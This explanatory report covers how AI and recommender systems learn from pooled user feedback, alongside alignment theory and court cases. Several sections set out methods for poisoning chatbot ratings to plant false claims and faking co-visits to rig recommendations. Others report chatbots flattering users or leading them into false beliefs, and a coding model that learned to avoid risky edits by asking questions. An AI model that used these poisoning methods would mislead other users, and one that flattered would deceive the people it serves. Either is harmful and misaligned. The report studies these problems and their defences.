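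The closest thing to a direct test on real ratings used conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

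The researchers then looked at the rarer conversations that showed signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average when users had come to believe something false, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, for instance by sending a message it had written, and many of these users said they regretted it. These results are consistent with users rating down only the harms they notice.

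The contrast partly results from the method, because the software often used the user's regret to identify the second kind of case. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, where the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But the 2% experiment suggests that training can find rare harms that users approve of.

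### What developers changed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the update, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several personalities. In a fuller account in May, it said it would also test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model for bad behaviour even when trials with users looked good. It also planned to listen more to its expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early.

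Waiting to measure users' long-term satisfaction should help with the booking lie, since the user finds out at the airport. It would do little for someone who never stops believing the conspiracy theory. Personalisation could make flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

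Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to tell the judge what to reward. In the same study, the researchers trained a small model with judges whose instructions either stressed or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with playing them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the figure illustrates a possible result of careless instructions rather than a typical one. The preference model that Anthropic uses in training did somewhat better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose between responses to 360 deliberately difficult prompts, it didn't favour the disempowering responses much, but it didn't screen them out either.

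Some developers have begun to measure how a model affects people instead of whether they approve of it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measure how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and separately whether participants change their beliefs or their decisions when something real is at stake. Such tests could catch a model that misleads people without displeasing them. But they require recruiting participants, which would be hard to do for every release at a company that updates its model every five hours.

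## How users manipulate a system through their feedback

Users can also manipulate the system. Suppose the owner of the Rochester pub pays a hundred people to search for "norton pub" and click on its website. The search engine pools their clicks with everyone else's, so Ben, in Ohio, sees the pub at the top of his results. This helps the owner but makes the search engine worse for strangers like Ben. If the engine learned only from each person's own history, the paid clicks would affect only the clickers' own results.

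Feedback poisoning means giving feedback strategically to change what a system does for other users. It is possible because the system pools feedback from many users. Pooling also gives honest users little reason to take care over a click or a rating, since it hardly changes what they see themselves, while a seller can profit from faking thousands of them.

### Fake clicks and fake profiles

The simplest method is click fraud, in which people click on things that don't interest them, or use programs to do so. Correcting for position bias can increase the effect of these clicks, because a fake click on a result that few users look at gets the same large weight as an honest one. For the page that only 1% of users examined, each click has a weight of 100, so five fake clicks would double the weighted total from 500 to 1,000. Clipping reduces this effect by capping the weights. Fake clicks also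 work best on new pages, where an early lead can last.

Many websites recommend items by counting co-visits, meaning how often people view two items in the same session. This is how lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed" work. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks*, published in 2017 by researchers at Iowa State University, explains how an attacker can fake the visits. One common formula scores how closely item *t* is related to item *j*:

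score = co-visits of *t* and *j* / (views of *t* × views of *j*)

Suppose the last video on *j*'s list has 10,000 views, 1,000 of them in the same session as *j*. The views of *j* affect every candidate equally, so the ranking depends on the ratio of co-visits to the candidate's own views, here 0.1. A newer video has 450 views and no co-visits with *j*. After *m* fake sessions that open both videos, its ratio is *m*/(450 + *m*), which passes 0.1 at the 51st session. A video that started with 4,500 views would need 501, so obscure items take the fewest fake sessions to promote.

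The researchers tried this on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn for three weeks. On each site, they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to push off other items' lists. They used a single server and a service costing about $10 a month that disguised where the visits came from. On YouTube, about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours changed more than half of the lists they targeted. The attack succeeded less often on eBay, which hides items' view counts, so the researchers wasted visits on bad guesses. In a simulation, showing view counts only in bands of 2,000 made the attack about 40% less effective.

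The researchers avoided very popular videos, whose recommendation lists would have taken far more visits to change. YouTube was introducing a more complex recommender, and they didn't know whether the attack would work on it. The experiment shows how little effort it took to manipulate big commercial sites in 2017, but not how well the same method would work now.

Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to confuse Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". An honest user presses that button to rescue one message, but the filter also learns from it what to let through to other people. Bursztein (2018), who describes the attempts from inside Google's anti-abuse work in *Attacks against machine learning*, doesn't reveal how far they succeeded. In an earlier test, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made another filter, SpamBayes,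 useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

People also use feedback to make things harder to find. According to Bursztein, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Apple's and Google's app stores in 2017.

The overall damage from fake feedback is harder to estimate. *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (2018) reports that researchers removed spammers' reviews from several real collections, expecting recommenders to predict ratings more accurately, but accuracy did not improve on most of them. This suggests that fake reviews do little harm to the average recommendation, but an average over thousands of restaurants would barely change if an attack moved one of them to the top of the list, which may be all the attacker wants.

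### Planting false facts in a chatbot

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) shows that users can teach a chatbot a false statement through their ratings, even though they can rate only what the chatbot writes. The attacker writes a request that leads the model to sometimes give a false statement and sometimes a harmless one, then approves only the false one. If the company trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the false statement. Because models generalise, the change can also affect the answers other people get when they ask an ordinary question on the same subject.

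The attack works only if the model produces the false statement some of the time. The attacker needs an instance of it to approve, and approval would change the model very little if it already produced the statement every time.

Hilel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which they trained with KTO. They tried to teach it that a "wag" is an animal living in the African jungle. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings in the training data. The researchers then gave the model questions with two possible answers and recorded which one it gave the higher probability. The model favoured the planted claim 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after one version of it, and 65% after another. When the researchers wrote the approved responses themselves, as someone with access to the company's training data could, the figure was 97%. Restricting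 attackers to rating the model's own responses therefore makes the attack less effective but doesn't prevent it.

A separate experiment used false financial news, such as a report that US unemployment had suddenly jumped to 10.4%. With 2,000 ordinary ratings in the training data, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the poisoned ones had somewhat less effect but still raised the preference from 32% to 73%.

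This is less alarming than it sounds, because the ordinary ratings were about other subjects and came from data the model had already trained on. Nobody in the experiment asked about unemployment and approved the correct figure, as some users of a real chatbot would. The result shows that unrelated feedback doesn't remove a planted claim, but not whether honest feedback on the same subject would.

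Multiple-choice tests also exaggerate what users would see. Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues presented an extended version of the work at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, and their poster includes results for answers in the model's own words:

| Planted claim | Model prefers it in multiple choice | Model repeats it in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| The invented animal | 65% | 11% |
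| False financial news | 86.7% | 8% |

A false claim in 8% of answers could reach many people, but the effect is much smaller than the one measured with multiple-choice questions. The extended *LLM Hypnosis* also reports that the attack works with DPO, so it isn't specific to KTO.

The attacker in the main test supplied 10% of the ratings, which would be very difficult on a large service. If a company collected a million ratings between updates, the attacker would have to supply 100,000 of them. But if the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, a few hundred might be enough, and one determined person could supply those. The poster by Hilel and colleagues supports this possibility, as does another study of poisoned training data, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). However, the largest test by Hilel and colleagues used only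 10,000 ordinary ratings, so the pattern may not hold for millions. They also tested only one small model and didn't filter suspicious ratings. Companies may already filter them, but most don't disclose how they handle feedback.

### Users who act together

Some researchers defend a form of strategic feedback. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied groups of users who agree to change their data so that a company's model serves them better. Some social media users already do this informally by sharing a screenshot of a harmful post instead of the post itself, so that the algorithm won't count the share in the post's favour.

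Hardt and colleagues argue that one person usually has no influence over a model trained on everyone's data, but that a small group can have a lot. (The lone attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* was an exception because the researchers let one person supply a tenth of the ratings.) They tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a gig-work platform, using a language model trained to tag each résumé with skills. A simulated group inserted a rare formatting character throughout its members' résumés and labelled them all with one chosen skill. Fewer than 125 altered résumés, under 0.5% of the training data, were enough to make the model reliably assign that skill to other résumés containing the character.

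When the group could change the text but not the labels, it needed about 1% to 5% of the data, depending on the skill. In a system that learns from behaviour, clicks and ratings serve as the labels, and users control those directly.

A small group can succeed if its signal is rare, because the model has little other evidence about what the signal means. Let ξ be the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal, and let Δ, which is at most 1, measure how strongly those records point to a different label. For a model that fits its data perfectly, a group is certain to reach a success rate *S* if its share of the data is at least:

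Δξ / (Δξ + 1 − *S*)

In the worst case, where Δ is 1, a group making up 1% of the data is large enough to reach a 90% target if one in 1,000 ordinary résumés contains the character. If one in 10,000 does, 0.1% is enough. The same reasoning may explain why it was easy to teach a chatbot about an animal that nobody else had mentioned.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, applied the idea to music by taking a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to suggest the next songs for a playlist and training it on Spotify users' playlists. In their simulation, fans of a little-known artist each added one song to a playlist they owned. This had almost no effect when they always put the song at the same position, but worked much better when they put it straight after a song that few other playlists contained, because the model then had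 few other examples of what should follow.

They measured success by amplification, the share of other people's playlists that get the song as a recommendation divided by the share of playlists the fans altered. With this method, groups controlling as few as 60 playlists achieved an amplification of up to 25. At that rate, fans who altered 0.025% of playlists, or about 245, would get the song recommended for about 0.6% of other people's playlists. Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations displaced a relevant song, and no particular artist lost much.

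Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, users and companies have different goals, and users may legitimately pursue their own by choosing what data to share. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner add that the fans in their study use real accounts and make one small change to playlists they still enjoy, whereas attackers invent whole profiles. They also admit that one person with many playlists, or a star who already dominates the charts, could use the same method. Fans of famous artists do organise; *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a 2021 news report about Taylor Swift fans sharing tips on how to make the old version of her album *Fearless* disappear when she released a new one.

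A campaign's effect on other people seems a better test of its legitimacy than whether it used real accounts, since the 4chan users who rated CNN's app may well have used theirs. By that test, the playlist campaign is fairly harmless. The résumé campaign is more doubtful, because the model assigned the skill whether or not the person had it, which could mislead employers and take work from qualified freelancers.

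Groups like these are also hard to form, because people can benefit without joining. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining has a cost *c*, and outsiders get a fraction γ of what members get. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success exceeds *c*/(1 − γ). If success is on a scale from 0 to 1, joining costs 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, the group's success must exceed 0.5 before anyone has a selfish reason to join. One person with fifty fake accounts avoids this problem because they don't need anyone else to join. Rival groups may also cancel out each other's efforts, a problem studied in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026).

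### Filtering feedback and what it costs

One defence is to cap how much each account can contribute. Bursztein recommends either setting a fixed limit or giving reports less weight as an account sends more of them. If a chatbot company counted at most five ratings from each account, an attacker who wanted 200 ratings to count would need 40 accounts.

The cap also discards honest feedback. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot users, 100 heavy users sent 20 signals each and the other 900 sent one each. A cap of five would remove 1,500 of the 2,900 signals. The answer that most people prefer would then win, with 52% of the signals instead of 36%, so a defence against manipulation can also make pooling fairer. But caps reduce precision for honest users, and attackers can get around them by buying more accounts. Bursztein blames the widespread use of such limits for much of the black market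 in accounts and internet addresses.

Companies can also look for anomalies, such as an unpopular video that suddenly gets hundreds of co-visits with the same few others. But a song that has just appeared in a popular film may produce the same pattern, so a strict filter will hold back some real successes. Fake users are also becoming more convincing. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use language models to imitate customers. They explain that profiles generated by fixed rules are easy to detect because they are too much alike.

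When a filter finds fake activity, punishing whoever benefits can be a mistake. Bursztein has often seen attackers add fake likes to innocent people's content, either to cover their tracks or to get those people penalised.

Another approach is to combine ratings so that extreme ones have less influence. Suppose 100 people give a restaurant two stars and 20 fake accounts give it five. The average rises from 2 to 2.5, but the median, the middle rating when they are sorted, stays at 2. This works only while honest raters are in the majority. If a restaurant has ten honest ratings, 11 fake five-star ratings are enough to raise its median to five. Sincere minority ratings also have little effect on the median, so it would not help people like the low-income students who had much to gain from hearing about Pell Grants. It is also little help with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which have no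 extremes to discount.

Waiting before using new feedback gives a company time to check it. Bursztein suggests running the new model on the same traffic as the old one, without showing users the new model's output, and comparing the results. Engineers can also require every new model to pass a fixed set of test cases. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, has little time for these checks, and slower updates would give up some of the benefit of fresh data. Fixed tests catch only the problems engineers thought to test for. When Hilel and colleagues planted their false claims, the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

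### A formal limit on one person's influence

Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single record can change the outcome of training, whereas filters have only a good chance of catching fakes. Its main purpose is to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set, but the same limit also restricts what a poisoner can do with one record.

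Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of data, *d* and *d*′, that differ in one record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes *S*:

P(*M*(*d*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*d*′) is in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding it. Let *S* be the set of models that repeat a certain false claim. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is negligible, and training without the attacker's record would produce such a model 1% of the time. Adding the record can then raise that chance to at most about 1.1%.

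With several accounts, the attacker can add one record after another, and each may multiply the chance by e^ε again. For *m* records, the limit is therefore e^(*m*ε) times the original chance:

| Coordinated accounts, one record each | Highest possible chance of the false claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 50 | No limit |

These are upper limits, and a real attack might achieve much less. But the guarantee that looked strong for one account offers little protection against the 40 accounts an attacker would need to get round a cap of five ratings, even if each account sent only one rating. The strictest setting that Solanki and colleagues tested had an ε of 1, at which the guarantee is meaningless after five records. Protection also depends on what counts as a record. If each rating is a separate record, one user who sends 50 ratings is equivalent to 50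 accounts that send one each.

The usual way of training a differentially private model shows why many poisoned examples can defeat its protection. For each example, software calculates how it would change the model's internal numbers. The software shrinks any change above a set size down to that size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. Suppose the noise is typically ten times as large as the biggest change one example can make. The noise hides the effect of one poisoned example, but a hundred that push in the same direction can add up to ten times the noise, so the model learns from them. The training method can't ignore them without also ignoring a hundred honest users who agree with one another, because the two groups would look the same.

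Solanki and colleagues confirmed this pattern in experiments with handwritten digits, photographs, résumés and bank customers' records. Under stricter privacy, a group had to be larger to plant its signal, but a company couldn't block sizeable groups without making its model much less accurate. The noise added for privacy hinders fans and freelancers as much as fraudsters. The researchers warn that a company could use privacy as an excuse to resist collective action, though they found no evidence of one doing so. Members of a group may also want some of this protection, because it makes it harder for outsiders to work out from the finished model who took part.

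To tell fifty people from one person with fifty accounts, a company needs information about who is behind each account. It could require proof of identity, or check whether accounts have the social connections real people tend to have. Either method would make fake accounts harder to run, but honest users would have to give up some anonymity. Neither would stop a group of real people who had agreed on what to click.

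## Who operates a system that its users help to train

Organised groups can change what a system does for other users, and so can ordinary people who are just searching for a pub. Definitions of AI alignment often leave out this influence because they cover only whether the system does what one person or company wants.

### The single-operator picture

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives an influential definition of an aligned AI system as one that tries to do what its operator, H, wants. An aligned system can still make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the person wanted. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, and that "what H wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying".

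*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system. A footnote adds that these could be different entities, which would make alignment more complex. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot built on another company's model, and that company trains the model partly on ratings from the bank's customers. The AI company created the system, the bank runs it, and both have some control. The customers would not normally count as operators, yet their ratings change how the chatbot behaves.

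Korinek and Balwit divide alignment into three steps: the operator works out its goals, the operator conveys them to the system, and the system turns them into actions. They note that inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers people's goals from their behaviour, can combine the first two steps. In the simplest case, the software serves the same person whose behaviour it learns from. When Google's software learns from clicks, however, it learns from the behaviour of users, while Google sets its goal.

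If H is Google, and Google wants people to find what they are looking for, the ranking that sent Ben to a pub in Rochester was arguably just a mistake, like the apples. But that result reflected what people in Rochester wanted. It is less clear who H is when a result depends on millions of clicks.

### The company as operator

The company decides how to interpret the evidence that users provide. Cursor sets how many points an accepted suggestion earns, Meta gave hearts and thumbs a smaller role in training its chat characters, and Google excluded clicks from the first stage of training Gemini, all without giving users a vote.

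Users influence the system, but the company still runs it and can also overrule them. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update even though the people who tried it before release had seemed to like it, and later wrote that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

Companies often don't foresee what their users will teach a system, but they still operate it, just as an employer is still the employer of someone whose actions it can't fully predict. Composer, for example, learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits, which nobody at Cursor wanted. The same problem arises whenever people delegate. Korinek and Balwit point out that an agent needs some freedom to be useful, and that this freedom causes trouble when its goals differ from those of whoever it acts for.

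A more serious difficulty is that the company's goal may be to give users what they want. That works when users agree. When they disagree, the goal doesn't specify what the system should do, so the result depends on the training method, which may, for example, rank answers by their Borda count. The company can change that rule but may not know it exists. It therefore has control, but the system may be carrying out wishes that the company neither shares nor has considered.

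### Users as joint principals

If the system carries out users' wishes, perhaps users are also its principals, meaning people on whose behalf it acts. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) at the University of California, Berkeley, work out what this would involve. They start from an existing model called an assistance game, which has one person and one robot. The two share the goal of getting the person the highest possible payoff, but only the person knows what produces it, so the robot has to learn by watching. The person has good reason to teach clearly and honestly, because any misunderstanding would lower that payoff.

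In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot acts for *N* people with different payoffs, *R*₁ to *R*_*N*. It tries to maximise some combination of these payoffs, such as their sum or the payoff of whoever does worst. Each person cares only about their own payoff and may get more by misleading the robot, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

Suppose Ana wants a chatbot's answers to be 100 words long, Ben wants 300, and the chatbot learns the average of what they seem to want. If both are honest, it writes 200 words. If Ben acts as though he wanted 500, it writes 300, which is exactly what he wanted. In general, a person who wants the average to reach a target should behave as if their own wish were:

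*N* × target − the total of everyone else's wishes

Here that is 2 × 300 − 100 = 500. Ana can respond by pretending to want 20 words, and Ben by pretending to want 580. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a strategic user can quickly compute the best exaggeration for a common family of methods that learn from demonstrations, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the system.

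Using the median would stop Ben. If a third user wants 150 words, the chatbot writes 150 words whether Ben asks for 300 or 500. But this works only if each person has one ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues note that people's preferences in real tasks are often more complicated.

An impossibility result based on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's work in the 1970s applies to preferences of any kind. A method of combining preferences is "straightforward" if every person has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Picking the most popular option fails this test. Suppose three users want design A, three want B, and a seventh wants C but prefers B to A. If the seventh user votes for C, A and B tie and a coin toss decides. If she votes for B, B wins, so her best vote depends on how the others vote.

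Gibbard's theorem means that a straightforward method for learning from several people must, if it uses no randomness, either limit the possible outcomes to two or let one person decide. If it uses randomness, it must be a lottery over rules that each either allow only two outcomes or depend on one person. A random dictatorship meets this condition because each draw selects one person to decide.

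The result holds when people care much more about what the system does later than about the action they are teaching it with. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues found a way out when the opposite is true. In their model, person *i* tries to maximise:

β × *R*ᵢ(own action) + *R*ᵢ(what the system does later)

The number β measures how much the action matters to the person for its own sake. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, a dishonest action loses the person at least β and gains them at most *M*, so honesty is best whenever β is greater than *M*. Smaller values of β can still reduce the number of cases in which someone has a reason to lie. With three voters choosing among three options, a third of the possible preferences give someone such a reason when β is 0, but only a ninth when β is 1.

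By this reasoning, a company should trust clicks more than thumbs-up ratings. Most people click on a page because they want to read it, and a programmer who accepts bad code has to work with it, but a rating has no such consequence for the person who gives it. People hired to promote a pub by clicking on its page are an exception because they don't care what is on the page.

Honesty isn't enough, however. In the first paper, Fickinger and colleagues proved that a system can serve a group badly forever even if everyone always picks their true favourite. Suppose Ana and Ben value three options like this:

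| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

If Ana always picks A and Ben always picks B, the system never learns that C would be the best compromise. This problem can't arise with a single user, whose favourite is also the best choice. The researchers propose carrying out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so that people have to reveal their second and third choices. This rule would be very annoying for users of a search engine.

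Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen when principals disagree. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues see two conflicts. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a normal person while users wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted a kind of entertainment that other users didn't. If users were joint principals, so were the pranksters, and Tay was doing what some of its principals wanted. Microsoft took Tay offline, which suggests that it didn't share control with anyone.

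Calling users principals also overstates what they have asked for. Korinek and Balwit use the word for someone who delegates a task. When Ana searches for "norton pub", she is a principal because she delegates the task of finding her a page. She doesn't delegate the task of ranking pages for Ben, and she may not know that the system uses her click as evidence when it ranks them.

### Users as people who affect one another

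An economist might call the effect of Ana's click an externality, because it falls on someone who neither agreed to it nor is compensated for it. Korinek and Balwit use externalities to distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It is socially aligned if it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

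A hypothetical operator called Mark illustrates the difference between direct and social alignment. His recommender maximises engagement on a social network and also makes its users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and doesn't care, the same system with the same effects is doing what he wants and has failed only at social alignment.

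The externalities Korinek and Balwit describe are effects of an operator's system on other people. When a system pools feedback, its users also affect one another through the company. Many of these effects are good, as when people who retype a misspelled query help the next person who makes the same mistake. The Rochester clicks harmed Ben slightly. Korinek and Balwit suggest weighing the harm against the benefit, not removing every externality. Users can't do this themselves because they can't see whom their clicks affect, but the company can at least measure the combined effect.

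Someone still has to decide what the right balance is. Korinek and Balwit accept that no general method can turn conflicting individual preferences into one consistent ranking of all the options. They propose holding AI systems to the choices nearly everyone agrees on, and leaving the rest to freedom of choice or to politics. This would rule out a search engine that spreads lies about people, but it wouldn't help decide whether a chatbot should write 100 words or 300.

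LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system can only be aligned relative to a particular principal, so it can be well aligned for one person and badly aligned for another. LaCroix groups users with developers and companies, as people who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, and contrasts them with everyone it affects. The worst problems arise when the people affected are outside the first group. In predictive policing, for example, software sends police to areas with many past arrests, and the extra police make more arrests there. The residents have the least chance to correct the data, and it would make little difference to them whether the system served one operator or a million users.

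### A harmful suggestion learned from other people's searches

In May 2010, the founder of a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics typed his own name into Google. The court papers call him R.S. Google's autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a query, offered his name followed by "Scientology" and by "Betrug", German for fraud. Its software chose suggestions partly by how often other people had searched for them. R.S. said he had no connection with Scientology, had committed no fraud, and could find no search result linking him to either.

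He and his company sued, and two courts in Cologne rejected their claims. The higher of the two reasoned that the suggestions meant only that earlier users had typed those words or that the words appeared on linked pages. Because this was true, the court said, R.S. had to tolerate it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned that decision in *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013). It held that people expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed, because Google designs the function to be helpful. The court therefore read the suggestions as a claim that R.S. really was connected with Scientology or fraud.

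The BGH's reasoning on who made that claim strongly supports treating the company as the operator. The court reasoned that Google's program had analysed users' behaviour and linked the words, so the suggestions were Google's own content. The company therefore couldn't rely on the legal protection for websites that merely store what other people write. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a case summary in a Stanford database, describes Google as a creator of content and not an intermediary. A Google spokesman said the company failed to understand why it should be responsible for search terms its users had used, according to *Google don't complete*, a report by the German broadcaster DW.

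But the BGH treated the suggestions somewhat differently from text Google had written itself. It accepted that such combinations could arise only because users had behaved in a certain way, and that offering autocomplete was a legitimate business. Google therefore didn't have to check every suggestion in advance. It became responsible once someone told it about an unlawful suggestion, and then had to prevent similar ones. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had broken that duty and whether R.S. should get any money.

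Christiano's definition doesn't help much with this case. Google presumably wanted useful suggestions, and the software offered the ones its counts indicated would be useful. At worst, it made a mistake about what Google wanted. Christiano also warns that alignment is hard to apply to systems with very low capabilities, and a program that counts queries is barely "trying" to do anything. R.S. needed to know who could remove the suggestion, and that was plainly Google.

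Treating the searchers as joint principals gives the worst result for R.S. Many of them may have been curious about a rumour, and the suggestion was convenient for them. If R.S. counted as a principal too, he would have one vote against theirs. The higher Cologne court came close to this view when it treated the suggestions as a report of what users had searched for.

The count may not even have measured independent curiosity. Suppose 1,000 people a month type R.S.'s name, and 50 of them add "fraud" without prompting. Once these earlier users' searches lead Google to suggest the word, 10% of the other 950 choose it. The monthly count rises from 50 to 145, and the suggestion accounts for about two-thirds of those searches.

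R.S.'s injury is best described as an externality, because thousands of individually harmless searches together hurt a man who had no part in them. But calling it an externality doesn't determine who should prevent the harm or pay for it. The BGH required R.S. to find the suggestion and report it, and Google then had to keep it from coming back. R.S. bore most of the harm that occurred before the report, since German law awards money for such injuries only within narrow limits. This is a sensible compromise for a system that produces millions of suggestions, though it works better for a businessman who can afford a lawyer than for someone who never learns what Google suggests after their name.

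Removing a false claim also works better with a table of counts than with a trained model. Google can block a pair of words. If a chatbot has learned a false claim about someone from its users, its operator has no row to delete, and the model may word the claim in many different ways. A filter on the chatbot's answers might catch most of these versions.

"Operator" remains a good name for the company, because only the company can change the rules by which everyone's behaviour counts. It does not follow that the system serves only the company's goals, or that users are responsible for the results because they influence them. The right that protected R.S. did not depend on what people searched for or how many did so. Korinek and Balwit see such rights as a way to record the few things a society agrees on while leaving other choices open.

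### Who may use the pooled data

A company's control over a system depends partly on having sole access to its users' data, which courts and regulators can end. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors (*United States v. Google LLC*, 2025). Google had illegally protected its monopoly with exclusive contracts that covered about half of all US queries. Mehta treated the mass of user data Google gained as a "fruit" of that conduct, and antitrust law aims to take such fruits away. Google argued that the court should first determine how much of the data came from the contracts, but Mehta found no precedent that required this.

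The government asked for three sets of Google's user data: the data that feeds Glue, the data that trains RankEmbed (drawn partly from 70 days of search logs), and the data behind Google's generative AI models. Mehta ordered Google to share data from the first two. He excluded the third because he found little evidence that Google used people's search behaviour to train Gemini.

He also refused to make Google share its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and businesses, because Google doesn't derive it directly from user data. Some of its local information does come from users, who send Google details such as a shop's opening hours. Rivals therefore get data that people produced without thinking about it, but not the facts that some of them supplied on purpose.

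Google's expert warned that the company would have less reason to improve its search engine if rivals could benefit from the improvements. An expert for the government replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep improving. Mehta narrowed the order to address Google's concern. For instance, rivals will get a single snapshot of certain facts about the pages in Google's index and will have to collect the pages on their own.

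Chatbot companies can benefit too, because Mehta found that chatbots now compete with search engines to answer people's questions. The US District Court for the District of Columbia issued the final judgment and an explanatory memorandum in December 2025. To qualify, a competitor must meet security standards, accept regular privacy audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. It must requalify every year, although the court expected this to be easy for companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI.

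Competitors may use the data only to serve users through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product. They can't sell it or pass it on without permission from the court or a technical committee that helps enforce the judgment, but they may use it to improve their own algorithms. A person's click on a Google result could therefore help shape an answer from a rival's chatbot that the person may never have used. Competitors can also license search results from Google while they build their own engines, but the court agreed that they shouldn't use those results to train language models.

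The order may not survive, because both sides have appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. In July, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the government had asked the court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. In October, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported that Google wanted the whole finding overturned, on the grounds that it had simply competed well. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also still arguing in the lower court, where Google complains that enforcers want measures beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

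The European Union has a similar requirement in its Digital Markets Act, under which the largest search engines must offer rivals data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. In July 2026, the EU set binding rules for how Google must do this. The duty is based on Google's size and position and doesn't depend on a finding that it broke competition law, so it would still apply if Google won its case in Washington.

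Sharing data spreads control among companies without giving any to users. The US order determines which firms may learn from people's searches, and it addresses users' interests mainly as a matter of privacy. The district court said it had "serious concerns" about unrestricted use of the data, because even after safeguards it would probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals.

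### What users can see, refuse or withdraw

Individual users have some rights over their data, particularly in Europe. Korinek and Balwit cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to see the information a company holds about them and a "right to be forgotten". These rights are poorly suited to pooled feedback, because they cover each person's own data, while the system's outputs depend mostly on other people's.

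If Ben asked Google for his records, he would see his own search for "norton pub". He wouldn't see the clicks from Rochester that changed his results, and Google couldn't show him those people's histories without violating their privacy. R.S. could have deleted every search he had ever made without affecting the suggestions. It would be more useful to tell either of them which signals the system uses, how much weight they get and how long they last. Much of what outsiders know about this at Google emerged only because the government sued the company.

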